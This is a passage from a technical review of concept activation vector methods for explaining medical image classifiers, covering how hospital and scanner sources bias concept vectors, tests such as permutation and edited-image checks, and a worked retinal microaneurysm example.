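Networks can encode where an image came from. *Name that manufacturer* (2020) showed that networks can learn to recognise the manufacturer of a head CT scanner, and that the resulting bias can substantially affect classification and segmentation. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten foundation models, which are large networks whose activations other systems build on. In all ten, tissue patches from the same medical centre tended to have similar activations. The nearest neighbours of a patch reflected cancer type more than medical centre in only one model.

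The size of $H$ also depends on the network. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), two pathology models trained on both images and text encoded the centre less strongly than all the image-only models. None of these studies fitted CAVs, but they make it plausible that the hospital could contribute as much to a vector as the concept does.

COVID-19 detection models can fail on images from new sources when data collection links a label to a source. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that apparently accurate systems relied on confounding factors and failed in new hospitals. They blamed the way researchers had obtained the training images. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) also found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy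 on new ones, and pointed to X-ray machines and patient positioning as possible clues.

A simple check is to compare basic image properties between the positives and negatives. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one property. Sharpness and contrast distinguished the COVID-19 cases from the others in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The same check would work on concept examples, although it can only find differences in properties someone thinks to test.

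Removing the hospital's influence afterwards doesn't solve the worst case. Moyer and Golland (2021), in *Harmonization and the Worst Scanner Syndrome*, show that if a label is highly informative about an image's source, a predictor that ignores the source can't predict the label accurately. In the example, the average activations of the two hospitals' images differ by (1, 3), which is also the concept vector, so subtracting the hospital difference would also remove the information about fluid. The analyst needs images without fluid from the first hospital, or images with fluid from the second.

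### Pooling several collections

Drawing examples from several collections doesn't bias the mean difference if each collection supplies the same share of the positives as of the negatives. This can be hard to arrange because people often assemble a collection to study one finding.

In their diabetic retinopathy study, Storås and Sundgaard drew examples of four findings from four collections: FGADR, DDR, DIARETDB1 and IDRiD. All 81 IDRiD images contain microaneurysms, so IDRiD can supply only positives for that concept. If images were drawn at random from the pool, about two of the 45 positives would come from IDRiD, and FGADR would supply 66% of the positives and 68% of the negatives. These imbalances are small, but Storås and Sundgaard also balanced the other findings, which could have changed each collection's share.

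Only FGADR has labels for the remaining two findings, abnormal small vessels and the growth of new vessels, so Storås and Sundgaard took both the positives and the negatives for these concepts from FGADR. If they had instead treated every unlabelled image in the other collections as a negative for abnormal small vessels, all of the positives but only about 64% of a random negative set would have come from FGADR. The vector would then have included 0.36 times the difference between FGADR and the other collections. Some of the unlabelled retinas might also have had the finding.

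Using FGADR for both sets removes that difference but doesn't make the examples typical of the model's training data. FGADR supplied only about 4% of the images used to develop the grading model. Grade 3 images make up 35% of FGADR, compared with 2.5% of the largest training collection.

*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* pooled three related collections, including one of polyps and one of surgical instruments. Balancing polyps and instruments, as described earlier, doesn't necessarily balance the collections, because the polyp collection can supply images of a polyp without an instrument but no images with neither. If the collections differ in image processing, the vectors could include that difference. Any such difference is probably smaller than it would be between unrelated hospitals.

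Gamble and colleagues had less of this problem in their breast cancer study, because the concept patches and random patches both came from the study's own slides. This rules out the worst case, but the mix of laboratories may still differ between the two sets, since the concept patches came from only 45 slides.

### The same network with different concept examples

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the choice of collection matters for everyday photographs. Their ResNet18 recognised 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. They took concept examples from either ADE20k (19,733 images) or Pascal (10,103 images), which both have labels for objects and their parts. For each collection, they fitted logistic regression to the activations of the network's penultimate layer. They then compared the resulting vectors for 32 fairly common concepts.

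The vectors detected their concepts well, with mean areas under the curve of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. However, the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

A similarity this low could easily change a TCAV score. If the model's gradient pointed in a random direction, two vectors with a similarity of 0.08 would give sensitivities of the same sign only about 52% of the time. Real gradients aren't random, so the agreement could be higher or lower. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors but not the TCAV scores.

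Two other explanation methods also gave different results with ADE20k and Pascal. One explains a class by finding which labelled concepts predict the model's output. For a hockey arena, these concepts included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. The other names individual units after the concepts that activate them, and about half of the 123 units tested got very different names from the two collections.

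The researchers attribute these results to differences between the collections. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. A "bed" vector fitted to the Pascal images could therefore partly represent the person or animal.

Some of the disagreement probably comes more from small samples and the fitting method than from what the images show. At a rate of 0.5%, only about 60 of the ADE20k images used for fitting would contain a dog, so sampling noise could be considerable for rare objects. Logistic regression also adjusts its weights to whatever else varies in a collection, as in the earlier brightness example, so two classifiers can detect the same concept along different directions. Mean-difference vectors might have been more alike.

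Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend concept examples whose distribution is similar to that of the model's training images. In the supplementary material to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, they measure this similarity by replacing the network's final linear layer with a new one, trained only on the concept images to reproduce the network's own predictions. The new layer matched 75.7% of the predictions when trained on ADE20k and 63.7% when trained on Pascal. For a different network, which classified birds, it matched 89.3% when trained on images from the same dataset the network had learned from.

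This suggests that ADE20k is closer to the scene network's training data, but ADE20k also has almost twice as many images as Pascal, which would make the new layer more accurate. The test would be less useful for a two-class melanoma classifier, because a poorly matched set could still reproduce most of its predictions.

The experiment used one scene network and two collections, so its similarity of 0.08 isn't an estimate for medical images. Photographs of rooms and animals vary more in composition than chest X-rays. But the reason for the disagreement also applies to medical images. Concept images include surroundings and other findings, and they reflect how they were taken. A vector can represent any of these and still detect the concept accurately.

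### Changing the source of medical examples

The closest medical counterpart is *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, which fitted vectors for atelectasis with X-rays from either the NIH collection or CheXpert. Single vectors from different collections had an average cosine similarity of 0.10. As calculated earlier, vectors from separate batches of the same collection probably averaged only about 0.18 for NIH and 0.13 for CheXpert, so much of the disagreement between the collections is sampling noise.

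If the errors in the vectors are independent, an analyst can estimate the similarity without that noise by dividing by the geometric mean of the similarities within each collection:

$$\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{0.18 \times 0.13}} \approx 0.65 .$$

With unlimited X-rays, the two vectors would still be about 49 degrees apart. This is a rough estimate, because it depends on three small similarities and treats classifier vectors as if they were mean differences. The estimate suggests that the vectors have much in common, but changing the collection changes the direction substantially.

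The researchers averaged several vectors for each collection, which raised the similarity between collections to 0.41, and concluded that the vectors generalise. This agreement is above chance, since the similarity with random vectors was close to zero. But averages from the same collection had a similarity of about 0.97, so the averages differ much more between collections than within one.

The source of the examples also affected the explanations. The researchers used the vectors to exaggerate a finding in an X-ray, then scored how well the changed area matched a box around the finding by dividing their shared area by their combined area. For an enlarged heart, the averaged vector scored 0.36 with NIH examples and 0.22 with CheXpert examples. For atelectasis, both scores were below 0.04.

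The network in this study reconstructs X-rays and doesn't make a diagnosis, so there were no TCAV scores to compare. The collections also used different software to extract labels from reports, so some of the difference could come from the labels rather than the hospitals or scanners.

Lucieri and colleagues compared an existing skin cancer classifier's TCAV scores using concept examples from derm7pt with its scores using examples from PH². The effect had the same direction with both sources for typical pigment networks and for regular dots and globules.

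However, this is a fairly weak test of whether the source matters. Many of the PH² classifiers were barely more accurate than chance, and the researchers compared only concepts with an accuracy of at least 55%. They attribute the low accuracy to the small number of positive images in PH², so sample size changed along with the source. Two vectors can also give the same sign while pointing in quite different directions. If typical networks are more common in harmless moles in both collections, both vectors would partly represent the diagnosis, which would tend to make them agree.

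A cleaner test would take equal numbers of positive examples from two hospitals, with the same definition of the sign and the same mix of diagnoses. It would also compare vectors from separate samples within each hospital, to measure how much vectors differ because of sampling alone.

The later study by Lucieri and colleagues has a different mismatch. Its diabetic retinopathy models were trained on EyePACS, but the concept examples came from STARE. Because both the positives and the negatives are STARE images, any constant effect of the STARE camera cancels out of the mean difference. The camera could still change how the concept looks, for example by blurring small haemorrhages so that they activate different units. The vector would then describe haemorrhages as they appear in STARE, which may not be how the model detects them in EyePACS. The study didn't repeat the analysis with EyePACS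 examples, so the size of this effect is unknown. A reasonable first step would be to label a few dozen EyePACS images and check whether the STARE vectors still detect the concepts.

### Changing the images being explained

Schwinghammer and colleagues asked whether concept scores stay the same when the images being explained come from a new source. Predictions often get worse on such images. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that changing the scanner reduced performance in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanner.

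The researchers trained 16 network architectures to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles on each of three skin-lesion collections (BCN20000, HAM10000 and MSK), giving 48 networks. In each network, they fitted 20 logistic-regression vectors for each of eight derm7pt signs. They used the same vectors to explain images from all three collections.

To summarise the results, they defined a concept detection score. A sign contributes its TCAV score $T$ if dermatologists expect it to raise the output for a class, and $1 - T$ if they expect it to lower the output. The score is the average of these contributions over a group of signs and all 20 vectors, so 1 means complete agreement with the dermatologists' expectations.

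When networks were trained on the same collection, their median TCAV scores differed by 0.022 on average, and by 0.054 at most, depending on which collection's images were explained. Differences this small could be chance, since a TCAV score near 0.5 from HAM10000's 465 melanomas has a standard error of about 0.023. The training collection mattered more, and the networks trained on MSK had the lowest median scores.

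The largest difference for any one network was 0.238, in a network trained on HAM10000, for the signs of harmless moles measured on melanoma images. This is an average over three signs, so the total change is about 0.71, and one sign could account for all of it. Changes can also cancel out in the average, as when one sign rises by 0.3 and another falls by 0.3.

Schwinghammer and colleagues conclude that TCAV doesn't need extra work to handle changes between datasets. Their results support this only for changes in the images being explained, because every concept vector came from derm7pt. The study therefore doesn't conflict with Ramaswamy and colleagues, who changed the concept examples. A skin-lesion score could be stable across all three collections of explained images and still change if the analyst took the concept examples from PH² instead of derm7pt.

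### When the rest of the network is linear

Part of the stability may come from the choice of layer. If everything after the chosen layer is linear, then

$$h_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k, \qquad S_k(x) = w_k \cdot v .$$

The sensitivity doesn't depend on the image $x$, so a photograph of a bicycle would have the same concept sensitivity as an image of a melanoma. *E-TCAV* proves that a vector's score here, which is either 0 or 1, is therefore the same for any set of images. Agreement between hospitals is guaranteed at such a layer and isn't evidence that the explanation is robust.

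This result applies exactly to the layer that averages the activations just before the output in standard ResNet, Inception and DenseNet networks. Some networks also have dropout there, but it has no effect after training. Because averaging is linear, the result also applies to the last convolutional output in a standard ResNet or Inception.

Storås and Sundgaard used the last block of a DenseNet. In the standard design, the network then sets negative values to zero, so the gradient can vary between images. It can also vary in the 2020 study by Lucieri and colleagues, which used an earlier layer of an Inception network. In the everyday-photograph experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, only a linear layer follows the layer they used, but this doesn't weaken their result, because the vector $v$ still depends on the concept examples.

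Schwinghammer and colleagues took the first regularisation or flattening layer after the last convolutional layer, but didn't specify what followed it. They used the same vectors for all three explained collections, so a network with only linear operations after that layer would show a difference of exactly zero. In every group of 16 networks, the median difference for individual networks was between 0.013 and 0.030, so at least half the networks in each group had a non-linear operation after the layer. Measuring the sensitivity of a probability instead of a logit wouldn't explain the differences, because with two classes this only multiplies the gradient by a positive number.

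Even with a non-linear operation, the images may have only limited influence. Suppose one hidden layer follows, and each of its units outputs zero when its input is negative. Then

$$h_k(a) = \sum_j u_j \max(0,\, r_j \cdot a + b_j), \qquad S_k(x) = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} u_j\,(r_j \cdot v),$$

leaving out points where a unit's input is exactly zero. The image affects the sensitivity only by determining which hidden units are active. If the same few units matter for nearly all melanomas, changing the hospital will rarely change the sign.

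*E-TCAV* provides some evidence on how common this is. It compared TCAV scores at several layers with the scores at the averaging layer, using melanoma classifiers and derm7pt concepts. It measured agreement as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the scores. With mean-difference vectors, agreement across five late layers was 0.89 to 1.00 in ResNet50, 0.72 to 1.00 in Inception and 0.55 to 0.95 in DenseNet. At the averaging layer, each vector gives every image the same sign, so high agreement suggests that most images also share a sign at the earlier layers. The lower values for DenseNet show that they don't always.

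A better test of whether explanations hold across hospitals would use a layer well before the output. It would also report each sign separately, along with the size of the model's sensitivity to it, which the TCAV score does not measure.

### Matched or varied examples

Matching the concept examples to the training images helps because the network's activations for unfamiliar images may be a poor guide to how it processes the kind it was trained on. But matching them in every respect would also reproduce the training data's biases. For example, a perfectly matched set of pneumothorax images would show chest drains as often as the training images do.

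It is better to match images on characteristics such as device, resolution and patient population, and then balance the findings that tend to occur together. An experiment in *ICON decomposition* shows why the balance matters. The researchers trained a melanoma classifier on images without an artificial microscope border, so it couldn't have learned to rely on the border. They then tested it on sets of images in which the correlation between the border and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. Both mean-difference and classifier vectors gave the border substantial importance in every set.

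In a second test, a classifier had learned to use the microscope border but had never seen a timestamp. The two artefacts were correlated in the test images. With mean-difference vectors, the timestamp received about 9% of the total importance, more than the 5.6% it would get if importance were split equally among the 18 artefacts and diagnoses tested. With classifier vectors, its share varied between 0.5% and 11% depending on the test images.

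Examples from several hospitals are useful for a different reason. If a concept looks slightly different at each hospital, a vector from one hospital describes only that hospital's version. An analyst who wants to explain a model at a single hospital should use examples from there. For a claim about the model in general, examples from several hospitals are better, as long as each hospital supplies both positives and negatives. With $H$ hospitals, the analyst can calculate the mean difference within each one and then average the results:

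$$v = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\bigl(\mu_{P,h} - \mu_{N,h}\bigr).$$

A scanner's constant effect cancels within its own hospital, even if that hospital supplies 40 positives and only 10 negatives. If all the images were pooled first, the effect would cancel only if each hospital supplied the same share of the positives as of the negatives. Hospitals with very few images make the average noisier, so giving them less weight may be sensible.

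It also helps to compare the separate vectors before averaging them. If vectors from different hospitals differ much more than vectors from repeated samples of one hospital, the network probably represents the concept differently across hospitals. The average might then describe none of them well, and separate scores for each hospital would be more informative.

Pfau and colleagues, in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021), recommend taking concept examples from the model's validation images. These usually resemble the training images, but the network wasn't trained on them, so it can't have memorised them. They also recommend including the same number of images from every diagnostic class for each version of the concept. For streaks, this means equal numbers of melanomas and harmless moles both among the images with streaks and among those without.

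When several sets of examples are possible, one recommendation is to choose the set for which randomised, meaningless concepts give the least variable sensitivity scores. This makes a real effect easier to detect, but it isn't a good way to choose between hospitals. Images from one scanner might well give the least variable scores, so this criterion could select a set in which every positive example has that scanner's marks.

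## Testing whether the examples taught the intended concept

Even a carefully balanced set of examples can teach the wrong concept, because an analyst can only balance features that someone has thought of and labelled. The finished vector therefore needs testing too. Each of the usual checks finds some faults, but most can pass a vector that represents something other than its label.

### Accuracy on unseen patients

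An accuracy near chance on new patients shows that the vector can't detect its concept. There may be too few examples, the labels may be unreliable, or the layer may not represent the concept as a direction. Testing on new patients also exposes a vector that recognises individual patients or slides instead of the concept. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends held-out examples from other sites or scanners, which would expose a vector that depends on one hospital's images. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* describes fitting directions for chest findings and bone findings separately, so that a direction couldn't succeed by recognising the type of scan.

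None of these tests detects a feature that accompanies the concept everywhere. Suppose 90% of retinas with microaneurysms also have haemorrhages, compared with 10% of those without. A vector that responds only to haemorrhages will be 90% accurate in any hospital where this holds. But it will misclassify every retina that has only one of the two signs, so the analyst should report accuracy on those retinas separately. An everyday equivalent, from Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, is to test a "horse" vector on horses at the beach.

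### What a significant score rules out

The significance test protects against meaningless vectors. Kim and colleagues found that the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras in one layer of a network, but the test correctly rejected it.

However, the test can't show that a vector has the right name. For a mean-difference vector and an image where the model's gradient is $g$, the expected sensitivity is

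$$\mathbb{E}[g \cdot v] = g \cdot (\mu_P - \mu_N).$$

A significant score is evidence that the positives and negatives differ in some way that affects the output. The calculation doesn't use the concept's name, so renaming the folder of positives from "microaneurysm" to "haemorrhage" would leave every score and p-value the same.

The original test may not even rule out chance reliably. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau and colleagues replace the t-test with a permutation test. They shuffle the labels among the concept images, fit a new vector to the shuffled labels and calculate its score, then repeat this up to 500 times. If $S$ is the real score minus 0.5 and $S_n$ is the same quantity for shuffle $n$, then

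$$p = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} \mathbf{1}\bigl(|S_n| \ge |S|\bigr),$$

where $N$ is here the set of shuffles. The p-value is the share of meaningless vectors whose scores are at least as extreme as the real one.

Comparing a concept's score with the scores of meaningless vectors is a much harder test to pass than a t-test against 0.5. Suppose the meaningless vectors' scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so a score of 0.6 is unremarkable. If 500 runs with the same positive examples average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the t-test still gives a $t$ of about 22.

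To measure false alarms, Pfau and colleagues tested concepts on classes that seemed unrelated to them, such as textures on "great white shark". The original method found a significant effect every time. Their method found one in 13% of tests of textures on sharks and 5% of tests of colours on aprons, and in none after correction for multiple testing. Part of the improvement came from a different measure of sensitivity, described below. With the original measure, the permutation test still gave false alarms in 60% of the shark tests.

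These percentages are consistent with only about 15 texture tests and 20 colour tests, and nobody knows for certain that the network ignores colour when it recognises aprons. But the contrast is large enough to justify preferring the permutation test.

If several images come from each patient, the analyst should shuffle whole patients, because shuffling single images would make the meaningless vectors look less variable than they are. The test doesn't work on TCAV scores at a layer followed only by linear operations. Every vector there scores 0 or 1, so every shuffled score is as extreme as the real one and $p$ is always 1. Comparing the sizes of the average sensitivities avoids this problem.

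### Comparing vectors, sets and layers

Similarity between vectors can reveal an unexpected relationship but not its cause. Whether a similarity is high also depends on the method used to fit the vectors. Across everyday concepts, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.09 between classifier vectors, 0.21 between mean-difference vectors and 0.36 between mean-difference vectors with pooling. A similarity of 0.2 would therefore be high for classifier vectors but not for the other two types.

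Replacing the positives or the negatives shows how much the result depends on particular images. If new positives from the same source change the vector, the positive set is probably too small. If positives from another hospital change it much more, the vector also depends on the source. If only new negatives change it, the comparison population should be checked. Replacing images won't reveal an unintended feature that all the sets share, so agreement is most convincing when the sets come from different cameras, patients and annotators.

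Repeating the analysis in several layers is another inexpensive check. Nicolson and colleagues measure agreement between layers as

$$|2(r - 0.5)|,$$

where $r$ is the share of layers in which the concept's TCAV score is above the average for random vectors. The result is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for a network trained on synthetic shapes and 0.87 for one trained on everyday photographs, but 23% and 14% of the individual values were 0.5 or lower. In one case, the concept "cross" appeared to raise a class's output in one layer and lower it in another, even though the vectors detected crosses with over 93% accuracy in both.

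A conflict like this is a good reason not to report one layer's score as a fact about the model. Agreement between layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because every layer's vector comes from the same example images, with the same flaws.

### Reviewing the highest and lowest images

An expert can review new images ranked by their score along the vector. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes with a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the vector partly represented business clothes. This kind of review works well for finding a visible feature that dominates the vector, like the surgical ink in the skin study described earlier.

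Subtle features are harder to catch by looking at a vector's top-ranked images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that these images gave a useful overview but revealed misleading cues less well than maps of where each vector responds. They also warn of confirmation bias, since people who know the intended concept tend to see it, so a reviewer should describe what the images have in common before learning which concept was intended. Including images from the middle of the ranking and high-scoring images labelled as negatives also helps. If those negatives show the concept, their labels need correcting; otherwise, whatever they share may be what the vector represents.

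### Adding or removing the concept

Editing an image and comparing it with the original is the most informative check, because little besides the edited feature should differ. If adding microaneurysms raises the image's score along the vector, the vector responds to them. The classifier's output for grade 1 may not rise with that score, but if it does, the model responds to microaneurysms too.

Pfau and colleagues used edited images as ground truth in two experiments. In the first, they gave pictures of clothing new textures, with spirals on all the T-shirts and zigzags on the other shirts. They trained a network on these pictures, then blended new textures into test images to see how much the predictions changed.

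The second experiment used Camelyon16, a collection of lymph node slides. The researchers increased the contrast of cancerous tissue in the training images, so that contrast became a clue to cancer. They then changed the contrast of test images by 3%, a difference an expert could easily miss, and recorded how the prediction changed.

They compared the true changes with the predictions of two methods. TCAV uses the gradient, which describes an infinitely small step along the vector. Their own method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), takes a step of a fixed size $\alpha$ and measures the change in the predicted probability $p_k$:

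$$s_k(x) = p_k\bigl(f(x) + \alpha v\bigr) - p_k\bigl(f(x)\bigr).$$

| Measure | Chance level | Clothing: RCAV | Clothing: TCAV | Slides: RCAV | Slides: TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of images ranked in the right order | 50% | 64% | 53% | 92% | 45% |
| Area under the curve for finding the most sensitive quarter | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Average precision for the same task | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.27 |

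The two methods choose examples the same way but use the resulting vector differently, so TCAV's poor results here don't mean that the contrast examples were bad. An analyst who saw only those results might have replaced a good set. The slide results in the table also come from TCAV's worst layer. In three other layers it ranked 68–70% of pairs correctly, compared with 83–91% for RCAV. TCAV was designed to describe whole classes, so ranking single images is a demanding test for it.

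Edited pairs can also test a vector directly. The shift $f(x') - f(x)$ between an original image $x$ and its edited version $x'$ shows how the concept moves that image's activation. If the shifts point in very different directions, no single vector can describe the concept well, however good the examples are. By Pfau and colleagues' measure, one direction captured 24–44% of the shifts for clothing textures, depending on the layer, and 37–84% for contrast. They think this explains the weaker results on clothing.

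Moving activations along the vector, often called steering, tests whether the direction affects the model's output. It doesn't test whether the vector represents the intended concept, because a wrongly labelled vector can steer a model just as well as a correctly labelled one.

All these checks require someone to suspect the right alternative. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on artificial signals, including a hospital tag on hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a network as relying on a signal if adding it to images the network had assigned to other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to the class linked with the signal. TCAV detected visible signals such as the tag when the researchers tested for them specifically, but was less effective at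 detecting a blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. TCAV helped only when participants already knew about a possible signal and the signal was visible. None of the explanation methods helped people who hadn't been told what to look for.

*ICON decomposition* provides a partial safeguard by measuring how much of a layer's variation the listed concepts leave unexplained. A large unexplained share could mean that the list is missing an important concept, or that the network represents a listed concept in a way no linear method can capture.

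### Choosing between several concept sets

The slide experiment shows why Pfau and colleagues' first rule, equal class balance, is needed. Cancerous tissue had higher contrast, so high-contrast patches chosen without regard to diagnosis would have been mostly cancerous. The rule prevents this, but it doesn't balance anything else, such as cameras or other findings.

Pfau and colleagues' second rule applies when several sets of examples could define the same concept, such as plain colour patches or red objects for "red". They recommend the set whose shuffled, meaningless vectors have the least variable scores. The permutation test compares the real score with the spread of these scores, so a narrower spread makes a real effect easier to detect. They present the rule as a way to avoid missing real effects, but they didn't test it by comparing sets.

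Choosing examples for low variance can favour a stable but wrong concept. Shuffling discards the labels, so the spread of the shuffled scores can't depend on whether the labels were correct. Suppose one analyst splits 200 retinal images into two groups of 100 by whether microaneurysms are present, and another splits the same images by camera, also into two groups of 100. The shuffled scores would have the same expected spread for both analysts.

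The rule can also favour the worse of two collections. If a model's output rises for sharp photographs, shuffling images from two cameras will often put more of the sharper camera's images on one side by chance, which pushes the scores towards 0 or 1. Scores for images from a single camera don't swing in this way, so the rule may select those images even if their labels are poorer. Low variance is a reasonable way to choose between sets that have passed the other checks, but it is not evidence of what a vector means.

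### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining a diagnosis by its signs assumes that the network can detect those signs. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the equivalent assumption for everyday images. They trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from a pretrained network's features, then compared the classifiers' average precision with that of networks trained to recognise the classes. Average precision is high when images that show a concept rank above those that don't. The researchers adjusted it so that rare and common concepts could be compared.

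| Images | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Birds | 2.3% | 65.9% |

Some of the concepts that mattered most in actual explanations were also harder to learn than the scenes they explained. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five most important concepts in one method's explanation of it all scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). All ten scenes examined had at least one top concept that was harder to learn than the scene.

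Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. They call this a necessary condition for a correct explanation, but that seems too strict. If a network had five independent clues to a disease, each correct 70% of the time, a majority vote would be correct 84% of the time. The disease would then be easier to detect than any one clue suggests, even though the network uses all five.

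The comparison also favours the classes, because all layers of the class networks were trained on the task, while the concepts had only a linear classifier on fixed features. Using features from a network trained to recognise scenes made no significant difference, but that network was still not trained to recognise the concepts.

Low learnability is still a useful warning. In the melanoma study by Nicolson and colleagues, the network detected melanoma well, but the vectors for the clinical signs were not very accurate. To compare the two fairly, an analyst could fit one linear classifier for the diagnosis and another for a clinical sign, using the same layer and the same number of images. If the diagnosis is much easier to detect than the sign, the analyst should look for other features the network might be using.

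### Designing a microaneurysm set

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a five-grade retinal classifier uses microaneurysms to assign grade 1. Examples with and without microaneurysms can't be balanced within the two grades of most interest, because healthy retinas have no microaneurysms and grade 1 retinas have them as their only sign of disease. The balanced examples have to come from more advanced disease.

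Good negatives may be harder to find than positives. By Storås and Sundgaard's figures for FGADR, 418 of the 1,842 images have no outlined microaneurysms, but only 101 images are grade 0. At least 317 images are therefore graded as diseased but have no outlined microaneurysms. Some of these labels may be right, but graders often miss microaneurysms, so a specialist should recheck any of these images used as negatives.

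The analyst selects 100 positives and 100 negatives, each from a different patient, and sets aside another 100 patients for testing. Each set is half grade 2 and half grade 3, and both have the same mix of cameras, haemorrhages and exudates. The analyst keeps the images whole to avoid traces of masking. Storås and Sundgaard found no significant difference between whole and masked images, but their masked images were at least 520 pixels wide and high. That would leave about 70% of a 620 by 620 input, so their comparison provides little evidence about tighter masks. Based on the sizes Krause and colleagues give, a microaneurysm covers only about four pixels at 620 by 620, so the analyst checks that the lesions are still visible at that resolution.

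In this hypothetical case, graders see microaneurysms more easily in sharp photographs, so 80% of the positives are sharp, compared with 30% of the negatives. Examples from a second hospital have a similar imbalance. The vector may therefore partly represent sharpness, even though it is accurate on new patients and the second hospital's examples give a similar vector. Its average sensitivity for grade 1 is also significant in a permutation test that compares sensitivities instead of TCAV scores.

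Let microaneurysms move activations by (1, 0) and sharpness by (0, 2). By the overlap formula, the vector is

$$v = (1, 0) + (0.8 - 0.3)\,(0, 2) = (1, 1).$$

The classifier learned from graders with the same habit, so it raises its output for sharp photographs and ignores microaneurysms. Its gradient is (0, 1), and the sensitivity along $v$ is 1 for every image. The TCAV score is therefore 1, even though the true sensitivity to microaneurysms is 0. Shuffling the labels would usually give a sensitivity within about 0.3 of zero, so the permutation test correctly detects an effect, but the effect comes from sharpness.

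Edited images show that the vector also responds to sharpness. Adding microaneurysms to a photograph of a healthy retina raises its score along the vector by 1 but doesn't change the classifier's output for grade 1. Sharpening the same photograph raises both by 2. The analyst matches the sets for sharpness and asks a specialist to recheck the blurred negatives. The new vector is (1, 0) and its sensitivity is 0, so the classifier no longer appears to respond to microaneurysms.

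Other results would call for different changes:

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is near 50% on new patients | Resizing removed the lesions, the labels are poor, or the layer doesn't represent them | Inspect the resized images and recheck labels, then try other layers or add patients |
| Accuracy is good on familiar cameras and poor on new ones | The vector includes camera features | Add cameras, each with both positives and negatives |
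| Retinas with only haemorrhages score like positives | The vector includes haemorrhages | Add haemorrhage-only retinas to the negatives until haemorrhages are equally common in both sets |
| Separate halves of the positives give very different vectors | There are too few patients | Label more patients before interpreting the score |
| Pasting in lesion-free patches raises the vector's score as much as pasting in lesions | The vector responds to signs of editing | Improve the editing and repeat the test |
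| Added lesions change the output, but the TCAV score isn't significant | The gradient or the layer misses the effect | Measure a larger step, or use another layer |
| Added lesions raise the vector's score but not the output | The vector works, but the model doesn't use the sign | Keep the examples and report the negative result |

Each time the analyst uses test results to revise the examples, the test patients become a less independent check. A final group of patients, not used until the design is fixed, gives a fairer estimate of how well the vector works.
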